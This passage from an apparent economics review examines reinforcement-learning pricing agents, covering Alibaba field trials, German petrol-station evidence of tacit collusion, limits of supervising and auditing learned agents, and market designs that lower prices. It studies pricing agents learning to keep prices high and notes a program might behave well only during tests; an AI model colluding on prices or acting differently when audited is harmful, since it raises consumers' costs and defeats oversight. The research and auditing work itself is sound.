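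An agent that started with random prices would have lost real money, and no accurate simulator of the market existed, so the researchers pretrained the agents on records of prices set by specialists and older pricing rules. They then tested each policy on later records, counting only the days when the recorded price was close to the one the agent would have charged.

Liu and colleagues could not run an ordinary randomised test because, they write, it is illegal to show different customers different prices at the same time. Instead, they compared products priced by the agents with similar products of the same brand and category that managers priced by hand.

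In the first experiment, a deep Q-network chose discounts for 500 luxury products, mainly handbags and clothes, during a 15-day sale, while managers priced 2,000 similar products. The network's reward was profit per visitor. Before the sale, both groups of products earned the same revenue and profit per visitor. During the sale, the agent's products earned about 38% more revenue per visitor than the managers'. The agent's products also made a profit on average, while the managers' products made a loss because managers had cut some prices below cost.

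On one day the agent priced at a loss too. Revenue and profit then rose for the rest of the sale, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the earlier loss. Reinforcement learning should enable an agent to give up profit today to earn more later, but one such day is weak evidence that this agent had learned to do so.

The second experiment covered everyday goods, with 1,000 products priced by the agents and 3,000 by the managers. Revenue per visitor was so unstable for these goods that an agent trained on it might never have settled, so the reward was the change in revenue per visitor since an earlier day. The researchers compared the two groups by year-over-year growth in revenue per visitor, scaled so that the managers' average was 1. The deep Q-network scored 5.10 in the first 30 days and 5.03 in the next 30. In that second period, an agent that used deep deterministic policy gradient and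 could charge any price within its range scored 6.07.

These scores compare year-over-year gains in revenue per visitor, so they don't mean that revenue was five or six times as high. If the managers' products earned one cent more per visitor than a year before, the deep Q-network's products earned about five cents more. The paper doesn't report how much the products earned to begin with, so readers can't tell whether that gain is large. It also gives no confidence intervals.

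The managers usually set prices at the start of the month and later changed only the prices of products that sold below expectations. Some of the agents' advantage may therefore come from reviewing every price daily, which a much simpler program could also do. *Thompson Sampling for Dynamic Pricing* (2018) reports that a simpler learning method, Thompson sampling, raised revenue on another large shopping site. The method picks a plausible demand curve at random and charges the price that would be best if that curve were correct, so it experiments most when its demand estimates are least certain.

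The Alibaba experiments show that deep agents can price real products profitably. Liu and colleagues measured only the seller's own results, so we can't tell from the experiments whether rivals' programs were learning at the same time or whether prices rose above the competitive level.

### Learning programs with related jobs

Rawat describes several other live systems in detail. Most of them don't set a seller's prices, and some use no neural network.

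| Company | What the program decides | What it learns with | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Lodging Group | Average discount on a hotel's rooms | Table | 11.8% more revenue per available room |
| DiDi | Which driver gets which passenger | Table | 1.3% more driver income |
| Meta | Settings of a formula that bids for advertisers | Deep networks, during training only | About 0.17% on Meta's performance measure |
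| Alibaba's advertising business | Hourly setting for each advertiser's bids | Deep Q-networks | 13% more purchases per unit of advertising cost |

The hotel program comes closest to a pricing agent. It chose an average discount of 10%, 20% or 30%, and a conventional optimiser then divided the rooms among types of booking. The program's table needed about 330 cells, a tenth as many as in the standard pricing experiment. The program learned from live bookings in five Shanghai hotels in 2015. In one decision out of ten, it explored by moving at most one step from the discount that looked best. The chain adopted the system after the trial.

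A company's claim to use deep reinforcement learning can be true but misleading, as Meta's system shows. Meta used deep networks to help find better settings for an existing bidding formula, then discarded the networks. The live program is a fixed formula that a person could write down, with a couple of dozen numbers as its new settings.

Alibaba's bidding agents provide rare evidence from a real market with many deep learners. When ten advertisers with separate keywords used the agents, purchases per unit of cost rose by 35%. When a thousand competing advertisers used the same kind of agent, the gain was only 6%. Rawat attributes the difference to competition between the agents, although the two tests also covered different advertisers. The gain rose to 13% after the designers built in cooperation by adding the results of all advertisers to each agent's reward. The pricing agents in simulations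 are rewarded only for their own profit.

### What vendors disclose

Many sellers buy pricing software instead of building it. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, examined the promotional materials of firms that sell it to petrol stations. The vendors say their programs use artificial intelligence and machine learning, train on past prices, sales and costs, and keep updating as new sales come in. They also say a large majority of customers let the software run without human intervention. Clark and Ershov expect many of these programs to use reinforcement learning, but note that the developers provide little information about how their algorithms work.

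Vendavo, a vendor of AI-based pricing software, reported over 300 deployments in industries such as chemicals and manufacturing. That suggests pricing software is widely used, but we can't tell from the total which methods the software uses, since it would include both programs that estimate demand and programs that learn by trial and error.

Lawsuits over pricing software may concern a problem that doesn't require learning agents. By mid-2023, US plaintiffs had filed more than 20 suits against RealPage, whose software prices rental apartments, alleging that landlords used it to coordinate on higher rents. A shared program could help landlords coordinate by collecting data from competitors and advising all of them, even if it never learned from its own prices.

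### German petrol stations

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Since 2013, stations have had to report every price change to a public authority in real time, so researchers can follow prices at every station in the country. They don't have a list of the stations that use the software. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022) explain that such information is rarely available and show how to infer it from prices in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets*.

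Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, describe the method. For each station, the group looked for the week with the sharpest change in each of four measures:

- how many times a day the station changes its price
- how fast it reacts to competitors' price changes
- how strongly it responds to changes in the price of crude oil
- how strongly it responds to local weather

Because one sharp change could have many causes, the group counted a station as an adopter only if at least two of the four changes happened within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this condition, most of them in the summer of 2017.

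Adopters may differ from other stations in ways that also affect their margins. A good manager, for example, might buy new software early and run a more profitable station. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. This works only if the brand's decision is unrelated to conditions at the individual station and the brand did not change other parts of its pricing at the same time.

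Adopting pricing algorithms raised gas stations' margins by about 15% on average. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found an increase only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. When all did, margins rose by almost 40% compared with markets where no station adopted, according to Clark and Ershov.

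An earlier draft (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) gives more detail on markets with two stations. Average margins did not change when only one station adopted algorithmic pricing, but rose by 3.2 cents per litre, or 38%, when both did. Prices then rose by 4 cents per litre, which adds €1.60 to the cost of filling a 40-litre tank. The increase began about a year after both stations had adopted.

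Stations without a local competitor had no significant increase in margins. This is evidence against the explanation that the software merely predicts demand better, since better predictions should also help a station without rivals. In markets where both stations adopted the software, a station became more likely to cut its price immediately after its rival did, but its response to the rival's price rises did not change. The simulated tabular agents, by contrast, usually lower their prices whether a rival raises or cuts its own. Assad and colleagues interpret the year's delay and the quick response to cuts as signs that the programs learned to collude tacitly.

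### Why the petrol data can't identify the algorithm

The study infers adoption from pricing changes, which don't show what kind of program a station installed. Even the list of adopters depends on the method. The 2021 draft used three measures instead of four and classified about 30% of stations as adopters, with an average margin increase of 9%. The result for markets where every station adopted hardly changed between the two versions, so it seems more reliable than the average increase.

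A station's software could produce the same pattern without learning anything, by following a fixed rule such as "match any price cut at once". In the standard test market, a seller that cuts its price from 1.925 to 1.66 earns 0.41 instead of 0.337 until its rival reacts. If the rival matches the cut immediately, the seller earns only 0.292, so it has no reason to cut. The rule works better when the software reacts faster. Shell had already introduced a price-matching policy in the German market in 2015.

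Another possibility is that neighbouring stations used the same vendor. Harrington (2024) reports that stations in Germany widely adopted software from a2i Systems, but that does not show which stations used it or how the program learned. Clark and Ershov acknowledge that the data don't show whether competitors chose the same algorithm. If they did, the vendor's design or shared data could lead to high prices without two separate agents discovering them.

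The year's delay also has several possible explanations. The programs may have needed that long to learn, station owners may have gradually let the software make more decisions, or vendors may have updated it. Only someone who could examine the programs, or records of how they changed, could tell which explanation is right. The researchers say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the software firms or petrol brands.

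### From simulated periods to years

The table converts the length of several simulations into calendar time.

| Simulation | Periods | New price every 15 minutes | New price every hour | New price every day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hettich's deep agents begin to raise prices | 20,000 | 7 months | 2.3 years | 55 years |
| Frick's soft actor-critic agents, full run | 50,000 | 17 months | 5.7 years | 137 years |
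| Tabular agents of Calvano and colleagues finish learning, on average | 850,000 | 24 years | 97 years | 2,300 years |
| Deep Q-networks of Friedrich and colleagues, full run | 1,000,000 | 29 years | 114 years | 2,700 years |

At Alibaba's pace of one price a day, even the fastest of these agents would take decades to learn. Frick compares the simulations with the German petrol market, where prices change about once an hour. At that rate, Frick's agents would still look competitive after a year, which is about when margins at the German stations began to rise. If the German programs did learn to keep prices high, they either learned faster than Frick's agents or didn't start from scratch.

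An agent can avoid starting from scratch by pretraining on past data, and vendors say their petrol software does this. The best evidence that pretraining works in pricing comes from Alibaba's luxury sale. The agent chose only 15 daily prices for each product during the sale, so most of what it had learned must have come from the 90 days of records it had trained on.

However, past records can't show how a rival's new program will react if the rival was still setting prices by hand at the time.

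Combining data from many products could save even more time. A seller that uses one network for 1,000 products and changes each price hourly collects 50,000 records in 50 hours. Meta similarly combined data from 200,000 advertising campaigns for its bidding formula, giving it about 1.2 billion one-minute records, which a single campaign would have taken roughly 2,300 years to produce.

There is less evidence that this helps with prices. *Context-Based Dynamic Pricing with Online Clustering* (2019) tested a program on Alibaba's marketplace Tmall that groups similar products and learns from their combined data. The program doesn't use deep reinforcement learning. The researchers randomly chose 40 of 390 slow-selling products for the program and left the others under Alibaba's usual pricing. On 26 of 30 days, revenue per customer increased more for the 40 products than for the others. Because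 the test compared the program with Alibaba's usual pricing, it doesn't show how much of the gain came from combining the data.

It is also unclear whether the deep learning experiment at Alibaba used a separate network for each product. Liu and colleagues say that they trained separately for each product, and they suggest sharing data between similar products as future work. But they also describe pretraining on about 2.4 million records from 40,000 products. That is only about 60 records per product, which would be very little for training a separate deep network.

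Combining data from many products may also speed up some kinds of learning more than others. An agent can quickly learn from a thousand products how customers react to prices, but each rival still has to see a price, respond and adapt. In simulations by Friedrich and colleagues, training on data from several parallel markets prevented collusion. A seller that pools its data might therefore get a competent pricing agent much sooner, but not reach high prices any faster.

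## Why can the people in charge not simply watch the agent learn?

A firm that runs a pricing agent can record every price, every sale and every change in the agent's networks, but these records cover only what has already happened. To supervise the agent, the firm would also need to know what the agent will charge in new situations, how rivals would respond, and what the agent will learn next.

| What the operator can record | What is missing |
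|---|---|
| The agent's prices and sales | Sales at the prices it did not charge |
| Rivals' posted prices | Rivals' policies, such as how they would answer a price cut |
| Profit | Whether profit changed because of customers, rivals or the agent |
| Training error | Whether the critic's estimates are right |
| Network weights | What the next update will do to prices in other states |

Training error can be small while the critic is badly wrong, because the critic's target includes its own estimate of the next state. Suppose both sellers in the standard test market charge 1.80, so the agent earns 0.327 per period. With δ at 0.95, this stream of profit is worth about 6.5. If the critic's estimate is 10.0 for this price and 10.2 for the next state, the target is 0.327 + 0.95 × 10.2, or about 10.02. The error is only about 0.02, although the estimate for this price is more than 50% too high.

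The weights determine every price the agent would charge, but nobody can read a pricing rule from them. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) makes the same point about source code, which reveals little about how a deep network behaves. The next update to the weights is hard to predict because it depends on the next sale and on which old records the agent happens to draw.

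### A price that drifts from 1.50 to 1.80

Suppose the standard test market has 1,000 potential buyers an hour. An agent raises its price from 1.50 in January to 1.80 by March, and its rival's price rises over the same period. The agent's sales fall from 468 to 408 units an hour, while its hourly profit rises from 234 to 327. At least three explanations fit these numbers exactly.

Customers may have become less sensitive to price. If m, which measures how different the products are, had risen from 0.25 to about 0.47, and the quality a had risen from 2 to about 2.18, the competitive price would now be 1.80. Each seller would sell 408 units and earn 327 without any coordination.

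The rival may have learned to follow the agent's price increases. In that case, customers have not changed since January, but the agent learns that raising its price is profitable because the rival soon raises its own.

The agent's critic may instead be failing, overvaluing high prices and pushing the actor towards them regardless of what the agent earns. If the rival's software always matches the agent's price, profit still rises until both sellers reach the monopoly price of 1.925. Until then, people watching the profit could mistake the fault for successful learning.

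An operator can test each explanation, but most of the tests cost money. The figures below follow from the market's formulas.

| Explanation | Test | Result if it is right | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers changed | Charge 1.70 for an hour, and count sales before the rival reacts | Sales rise to about 460. With the old customers they would rise to about 507 | About 5 in profit per test hour, and more if the rival then cuts its price |
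| The rival follows | Move the price up or down at random times, and watch the rival's next price | The rival moves in the same direction soon afterwards | About 22 an hour if the rival matches a cut to 1.70, or 42 an hour if it ignores a rise to 1.90 |
| The critic is failing | Freeze the policy, and compare the critic's estimate with the profit that follows | The estimate is far from 6.5 per potential buyer | No sales lost directly, but about 90 periods of waiting |

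The sales test works only if it ends before the rival reacts. With 1,000 potential buyers an hour, chance typically moves hourly sales by about 16 units, so one hour is usually enough to tell sales of 460 from sales of 507. With ten potential buyers an hour, collecting the same evidence takes about 100 hours, which gives a rival that reprices hourly plenty of time to react.

The operator has to run the second test many times, because a rival may change its price at the same moment by coincidence. The test also can't show whether the rival learned to follow or its owner wrote a matching rule. More than one explanation can be true, so the operator still needs the other tests after a positive result on one. If both agents keep learning during the tests, the test prices become part of their experience and may change the behaviour the operator is trying to measure.

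Averages can hide such differences even in a simulation. In one of Murthy and Pandey's markets, demand fell to 40% of normal for a sixth of each episode. Prices also fell, and they stayed low after demand recovered. Yet the average price gain was 0.34, the same as in a market without a shock where sellers repriced more slowly. Demand fell by the same proportion at every price, which left the most profitable one-period price unchanged, so the drop doesn't by itself explain why the agents charged less.

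### Approving prices one at a time

A manager who approves each price before it goes live can still miss a drift from 1.50 to 1.80, because it may consist of 30 steps of 0.01, none of which looks alarming. The manager also sees only the agent's response to the current state. If both sellers keep charging 1.80, a manager who approves 10,000 prices in a row has seen the agent's response in one of 225 possible states, and still doesn't know what the agent will charge if the rival cuts its price. And the next update can change a response that the manager has already approved.

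Speed also makes it impractical to approve every price. An agent that reprices 1,000 products every hour sets 24,000 prices a day. Checking each one for ten seconds would take about 67 hours of work a day. Firms therefore tend to check exceptions. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues report that algorithms price the vast majority of products at the online fashion retailer Zalando, while managers monitor the decisions and can override them. They studied these overrides in two field experiments.

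Software that contains an explicit model of demand is easier to supervise. *PepsiCo Deploys AI-Driven Pricing and Promotion Optimization at Scale* (2026) describes a tool that proposes prices for the whole product range within limits that planners set on margins, revenue and volume. A planner can then change one price and immediately see the predicted effect on the volume, revenue and margin of that product and others. Planners still make manual changes to account for competitors' recent moves, which the model leaves out. A deep agent without a demand model can't offer this preview. Its critic estimates the long-run profit from a price, but not how many units would sell or what the rival would do.

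### What an override teaches the agent

An override also changes the agent's training data. Suppose a manager charges 1.60 whenever the agent proposes 1.80. If the software records the price as 1.60, the agent gets no new evidence about 1.80, so a critic that overvalues 1.80 stays wrong and the agent keeps proposing it. If the software records the price as 1.80 by mistake, the error is worse. Against a rival at 1.80, the agent would learn from data showing 606 units sold at 1.80, when those units were sold at 1.60 and a price of 1.80 would have sold 408.

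Even correct records of overrides can mislead the agent, because managers don't override at random. If they cut prices mainly when they hear that a rival is planning a promotion, the agent sees poor profits after price cuts and may learn that cuts reduce profits. Overrides cause a further problem in proximal policy optimisation, because its update is designed for prices that the agent drew from its own probabilities.

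Some firms deliberately use human pricing as training data. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer modelled each salesperson at an aluminium retailer from that person's past sales. In a field experiment, salespeople received their own model's recommendations in real time and could adjust their prices. Such a model reproduces a person's pricing habits, and copying alone does not remove the bad ones.

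Field evidence suggests that those habits matter. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* describes an experiment in which a pharmacy chain let local managers set prices. The managers began to use this freedom only after two months and tended to raise the prices of expensive drugs. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), managers at a car-parts retailer could override a data-driven tool that recommended which products to remove. Their overrides significantly reduced the profitability of the tool's decisions. The second experiment wasn't about prices, and neither study involved a deep learning agent, but both are reasons to doubt that human intervention automatically improves an algorithm's decisions.

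### Why a short trial can mislead

A firm might run its agent for a few weeks and compare profit before and after. If rivals are still adapting, the result depends on when the trial ends. Suppose two sellers both charge 1.78, and one seller's new agent cuts its price to 1.62. That seller's profit rises from 323 to 355 an hour, so a one-week trial looks like a success. If the rival then responds and both end up charging 1.50, the first seller's profit falls to 234 an hour.

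The opposite mistake is possible too. If both sellers charge the competitive price and the agent raises its price to 1.60, its profit falls by 6% at first but ends up 22% above its old level if the rival later follows.

A control group of similar products helps separate the agent's effect from a general change in demand, but the trial must still run long enough for rivals to adapt. A three-month trial in the German petrol market would have missed the rise in margins, which began about a year after adoption.

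### Explaining a deep policy

*Feature attribution* scores how much each input contributes to a network's output. One common version changes an input slightly and measures how much the output changes. Suppose an agent charges 1.78 as long as its rival charges at least 1.70, and 1.473 otherwise. When the rival charges 1.78, a small change in its price doesn't affect what the agent charges, so the rival's price gets a score of zero, even though it determines whether a price war begins. Larger changes would reveal this, unless the operator takes the test values from a log in which the rival always charged about 1.78.

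*Distillation* trains a simpler model, such as a short list of rules, to imitate the network. How well the imitation works depends on which states the operator tests it in. Under the milder punishment policy, for example, a seller charges 1.78 after equal prices and 1.473 after unequal ones. If both sellers always charge 1.78, the rule "always charge 1.78" matches every entry in the log but omits the punishment. The rule "always charge 1.473" is right in 93% of the 225 states, because prices are unequal in 210 of them, but it omits the only price customers pay.

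Both rules would score well on average accuracy. *When Aggregate Alignment Misleads* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) studies a related problem in a hotel-pricing simulator, where an AI system edits a pricing policy using only summaries of how the policy's prices differ from a benchmark across time periods, stock levels and market regions. A policy can match the benchmark in these summaries and still choose the wrong price in individual states.

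### Testing a seller's regret

An outside auditor can also judge the agent by its results, without trying to explain the network. The best-developed proposal comes from Jason Hartline and his colleagues at Northwestern University. Their test, which Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, extended, measures *calibrated regret*. For every price the seller used, the auditor asks how much more it would have earned by charging some other price on all those occasions, while rivals' prices stayed as they were:

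regret = sum over all prices p of [ largest average gain from charging another price q whenever the seller charged p ]

If both sellers always charge 1.78 in the standard market, each earns 0.323 per potential buyer. Either could earn 0.355 by charging 1.62 while the other stayed at 1.78, so each seller's regret is 0.032. Regret is zero when both charge the competitive price. The test counts a seller as non-collusive if its regret approaches zero over time. If every seller passes, no seller could have gained by consistently replacing one of its prices with another.

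For each round, the auditor needs the price, the sales, and the probabilities from which the agent drew the price, but not the agent's code or its rivals' prices. To estimate sales at a price the agent rarely charged, the auditor divides the sales in each round at that price by the probability that the agent would charge it. If the agent charges 1.62 with a probability of 2% and sells to 57% of buyers, that round counts as 0.57 / 0.02, or 28.5. Rounds at other prices count as zero. The average over many rounds is then correct.

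The original version of the test required the agent to charge every price with some probability in every round. The refined version drops this requirement but counts missing information against the seller. If an agent always charges 1.78, the auditor has to assume that everyone would have bought at 1.74, and that the agent would then have earned 0.74 instead of 0.323. The agent therefore fails, and an agent that always charged the competitive price would fail for the same reason. This makes the test suited to agents that keep experimenting and log their probabilities, as soft actor-critic and proximal policy optimisation can.

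A pass covers only one run of an algorithm. Hartline and colleagues give the example of a seller that flips a coin to choose between a collusive and a competitive program. If the competitive one runs, the seller passes. A pass also does not show how an agent that is still learning will behave later.

Their test can miss high prices if the auditor doesn't know the seller's costs. In the example above, 1.78 would be the best reply to a rival at 1.78 if each unit cost about 1.35 instead of 1, so an auditor who considers 1.35 plausible would find no regret. Hartline and colleagues found this problem in a simulation of two tabular Q-learners whose costs were 0.1 and 0.2. The agents mostly settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the equilibrium prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost, but only 0.003 assuming a cost of 0.3. With a threshold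 of 0.006, the seller would pass if the auditor couldn't rule out the higher cost.

Moderately high prices are also hard to detect. If both sellers charge 1.55, which gives a profit gain close to the average for Frick's deep agents, the regret is only about 0.002.

A seller can also fail the test without colluding, because an agent with a failing critic optimises badly and so has high regret. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes the test as a way to find sellers whose algorithms make statistical mistakes or have learned collusive strategies, but a failed test doesn't show which. Hartline and colleagues accept this ambiguity because good algorithms are easy to obtain and a profit-seeking firm has little reason to use a bad one. That argument is weaker for deep agents, whose training can go wrong even when the firm chooses a respected method.

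The guarantee also requires an enormous amount of data. With 15 possible prices, the highest being 1.97, and each charged at least 1% of the time, the formula of Hartline and colleagues requires about 630 billion rounds to detect a regret of 0.032 with 95% confidence. At one round every 15 minutes, that would take 18 million years. This is a worst-case figure, and the estimates in their simulation were informative after a million rounds. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend the audit for online markets with very frequent sales.

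Holding rivals' prices fixed is more controversial. A firm that wants to know whether a price cut will raise its profit has to consider how rivals will react. *Policy regret* accounts for this by measuring how much more a seller would have earned if it had switched policies and its rivals had responded. Hartline and colleagues regard algorithms that minimise policy regret as problematic, because they can settle at prices that aren't best replies to rivals' current prices. An agent that keeps its price high because it correctly expects rivals to retaliate against a cut would therefore fail the audit, even though it is maximising profit.

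Some recent laws and proposals in the United States instead try to stop algorithms from exchanging information, even implicitly through prices. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, argue that such rules would also exclude the competitive learners their audit is meant to approve. They prove that for a broad class of learning algorithms, there are games in which play always generates information a player can profit from. The proof constructs particular games, so it doesn't show that this happens in every market. In the standard test market, some learners settle at the competitive price, where no such information remains.

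### Questioning a frozen copy

A learned policy is in one respect easier to examine than a human price setter, because the firm can freeze a copy of the agent and check what it would charge in any state, as often as it likes, without losing a sale. The firm can also test new updates on the copy to see which prices change before it applies them to the live agent. A manager can say how she would respond to a rival's price cut, but she may be wrong, and nobody can test her in 225 situations with exactly the same memory each time.

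In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) use this advantage to build an audit. They query both sellers' frozen policies in every state and draw an arrow from each state to the next. The resulting graph shows how prices return to normal after any disturbance.

They expect a punishment scheme to create a bottleneck, because many states lead to the same low-price state before prices recover. Under the milder punishment policy, all 210 states with unequal prices lead first to the state in which both sellers charge 1.473. Counting that state, the bottleneck covers 211 of the 224 states outside the usual one. Under competition, most states can lead directly to the competitive price. The auditor doesn't need to know demand, costs or even which prices the states represent.

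Eschenbaum and Meylahn tested this on 1,800 pairs of tabular agents with different discount factors. The size of the largest bottleneck had a correlation of 0.67 with profit gain. Among patient agents with a profit gain above 0.8, the median bottleneck covered 223 of 224 states. The correlation was close to zero when agents hardly valued future profits.

The method is only a screening tool. No single cut-off works in every market, and a bottleneck can also come from arbitrary responses in states the agents rarely visited. The method can also miss a grim trigger, because permanent punishment makes most of the graph look competitive. A bottleneck also doesn't prove that price cuts are unprofitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that agents whose prices fall and recover after a cut can still be vulnerable to a longer plan.

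A firm can't normally build this graph by itself, because each arrow depends on both sellers' prices and the firm has only its own agent's policy. An authority could query copies of both agents, but it would have to verify that the copies match the agents in the market. The number of states also grows quickly, from 225 for two sellers with a one-period memory to over 38 billion for three sellers with a three-period memory. Hartline and colleagues add that a program might behave well only during tests, as Volkswagen's engine software did in emissions tests.

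### What regulators expect

*AI and collusion* (2026), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, recommends that firms using pricing algorithms understand how competition law applies, keep confidential information from rivals out of their pricing, and audit input data and statistical methods where needed. For software based on language models, it suggests testing different prompts and adding explicit instructions against collusion. These steps are optional, but firms that break competition law can be fined up to 10% of annual turnover.

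The CMA recognises that advanced systems told to maximise profit may learn to coordinate without anyone intending it. It can investigate a whole market and address coordination without first proving that the firms reached an understanding.

According to the law firm Bristows, the CMA said in March 2026 that a business is responsible for an AI agent's conduct in the same way as for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The business should know how the agent operates, limit what it may do, monitor its output and step in early if competition is at risk. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, reports that CMA guidance applies the same principle under consumer law. For a deep pricing agent, monitoring output is the easiest of these duties, but in the example of the drifting price, the firm could not tell from the outputs alone whether to intervene.

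European Union law covers "concerted practices" as well as formal agreements. In Financier Worldwide's *Q&A* (2026), the competition lawyer Henrik Morch explains that this includes any "meeting of minds" that removes strategic uncertainty between competitors, and calls the threshold deliberately low. It is less clear how this applies to two agents that learned separately. Eschenbaum and Meylahn caution that even a complete graph of both policies can't establish agreement or intent.

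The CMA may soon be able to examine more than price records. The law firm Osborne Clarke reports that the regulator could gain the power to request demonstrations of algorithms. Officials could then test what an agent would charge after a price cut that no rival has yet made, although an agent that is still learning might set a different price a week later.

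## What can steer a learning pricing agent?

A seller can steer its pricing agent by changing which prices it may charge, what it observes, how it learns or what it is rewarded for. A platform or an authority can change the market the agent learns in. None of them has to understand the agent's neural network to make these changes. However, the seller and the public want different results.

The seller wants high profits, steady prices and conduct that won't lead to a fine, while the public wants low prices. Economists measure the buyers' side with *consumer surplus*, the value that buyers get from their purchases beyond what they pay. In the standard test market, consumer surplus per potential buyer is

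0.25 × ln(1 + exp((2 − p_1)/0.25) + exp((2 − p_2)/0.25))

If both sellers lower their price from 1.78 to the competitive price of 1.473, consumer surplus rises from 0.44 to 0.715 and the sellers' joint profit falls from 0.65 to 0.45. Two sellers deciding together would refuse a change like this, so someone else would have to impose it.

### Repricing at different moments

Murthy and Pandey tested whether timing alone can lower the prices of deep agents, using two sellers that both learned by deep deterministic policy gradient. In the baseline, both agents set new prices at the same moments, twice per unit of time. In the other settings, each agent repriced at its own random moments and kept its price in between. The researchers also delayed the agents' information, so each saw what its rival had charged some time earlier. They trained five pairs per setting for 300 episodes of 60 time units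 and averaged the prices over the last 40.

| When each seller reprices | Observation delay | Average price gain | Profit per seller and episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together, twice per unit of time | None | 0.69 | 18.87 |
| At random, once per unit on average | None | 0.36 | 16.50 |
| At random, once per unit | 0.5 | 0.32 | 15.97 |
| At random, once per unit | 1 | 0.28 | 15.74 |
| At random, once per unit | 2 | 0.30 | 15.93 |
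| At random, once every two units | 1 | 0.34 | 16.25 |

On the standard market's price scale, the baseline corresponds to an average price of about 1.79 and the lowest result in the table to about 1.60.

Random timing clearly lowered prices, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The price gain fell from 0.69 to 0.36, and the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 0.14 to 0.53. Little of the drop comes from repricing less often. The baseline agents repriced twice as often as the randomly timed ones, but in extra runs with three seeds per setting, agents that repriced at random twice per unit still had a price gain of only 0.40.

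The evidence on delay is weaker. The fall from 0.36 to 0.28 is about as large as the typical difference between two runs with the same settings, and Murthy and Pandey report significance tests only against the baseline. The rise from 0.28 to 0.30 may be chance, since it rests on five seeds, though they describe it as a sign that too much delay can backfire. In the extra runs with two price changes per unit, the price gain fell steadily to 0.21 as the delay increased to 2.

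Murthy and Pandey suggest that agents that reprice together can respond to each other's price rises immediately, while under random timing an agent may already have changed its price again by the time its rival responds. They infer reward and punishment in the baseline from prices that climbed and then levelled off. But Frick's PPO agents also reached stable high prices without any punishment, so a price path alone can't show whether agents are rewarding and punishing each other.

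Another possible explanation is that the agents with random timing had less practice. At one price change per unit, each seller made about 18,000 price changes, half as many as in the baseline. Frick's agents still looked competitive after 10,000 periods. Murthy and Pandey acknowledge that longer training might restore stable high prices. They also tested only two sellers that repriced equally often.

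Repricing too often could make the critics fail. At five random price changes per unit and a delay of 1, this failure made prices diverge far above the monopoly price in two of the five runs. An authority that required random timing might therefore also need to limit how often agents reprice.

With a delay of 1, prices are lower and each seller's profit is 17% below the baseline. If both sellers charge the average price, consumer surplus rises from about 0.44 to 0.60. A market organiser would have to impose the rule, much as some stock exchanges slow down incoming orders with "speed bumps". The delay would also make sellers react later to real changes in cost or demand, a loss that Murthy and Pandey did not measure.

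### Hiding the rival's price

Hiding the rival's price completely, which should make it harder to punish a price cut, had mixed effects on tabular agents. Those that saw only their own last price charged nearly competitive prices in the simulations of Deng and colleagues, but high prices in those of Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn. Deep agents hardly reacted to such changes.

An agent may not need to see its rival's price to notice a cut. In the standard test market, a seller charging 1.78 earns a profit of 0.323 if its rival charges the same, but 0.236 if the rival cuts its price to 1.62. An agent that observes its own recent profit can react to that drop. In a real market, demand also varies, so the agent could mistake low demand for a rival's price cut and start a price war.

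Hiding prices can also backfire when sellers estimate demand. A seller that can't see its rival's prices has to leave them out of its estimate. The oblivious sellers in Wu and Zeevi's model leave them out too, and their prices can rise to the monopoly level.

### Learning from prices the agent did not charge

After a sale, an agent usually learns only about the price it charged. But if it knows the demand curve and sees the rival's price, it can also calculate what every other price would have earned. *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) compares the two ways of learning in a simulated market with identical products. Each unit costs 2, buyers will pay up to 10, and the lowest price above cost is 2.03. The agents have no memory and care only about current profit, so they can't support a high price with threats.

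Two agents that learned only from the prices they charged settled at a median price of 8.34 after about 4,600 periods. Two agents that learned from all prices settled at 2.13 in all 100 runs, after about 105 periods. On this price list, 2.13 is a competitive price, as is 2.03.

The high prices came from estimates the agents had stopped testing. The agents used optimistic initialisation, which means they started with high estimates of what each price would earn. Once both charged the same high price and earned more than they estimated for the other prices, they stopped trying those prices, even if the estimates were out of date.

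The agent can correct some of these mistakes without knowing the full demand curve. Asker and colleagues also tested agents that knew only that buyers don't buy less when the price falls. Suppose such an agent charges 7, sells one unit and earns 5. At 6 it would have sold at least one unit and earned at least 4, so any estimate below 4 for that price is too low. At 8 it would have sold at most one unit, so any estimate above 6 is too high. This rule lowered prices much more than random exploration did, and at less cost.

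The method helps a patient agent less, because the agent can calculate what a price of 1.62 would have earned this period but not how the rival would have responded in the next. Asker and colleagues found that patient agents using this method and remembering past prices still charged more than the competitive price, though much less than agents that learned only from the prices they charged.

A single seller may want this improvement. If its rival charges 1.78 in the standard test market, the calculation immediately shows that charging 1.62 would earn 0.355 instead of 0.323. But if both sellers use the method and end up charging 1.473, each earns 0.223. A seller trying to build a better agent may then unintentionally help the public by lowering prices.

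### More exploration

Asker and colleagues also let the agents that learned only from the prices they charged try random prices for 10,000 periods, then stopped the random choices and waited for prices to settle.

| Chance of a random price in period 10,000 | Fewest times the agent tried any price | Median final price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 14 | 8.03 |
| 10% | 24 | 6.27 |
| 40% | 48 | 4.15 |

Even with the most exploration, the median price was about twice the competitive one. In a live market, the sellers would also have had to accept 10,000 periods of frequent random prices.

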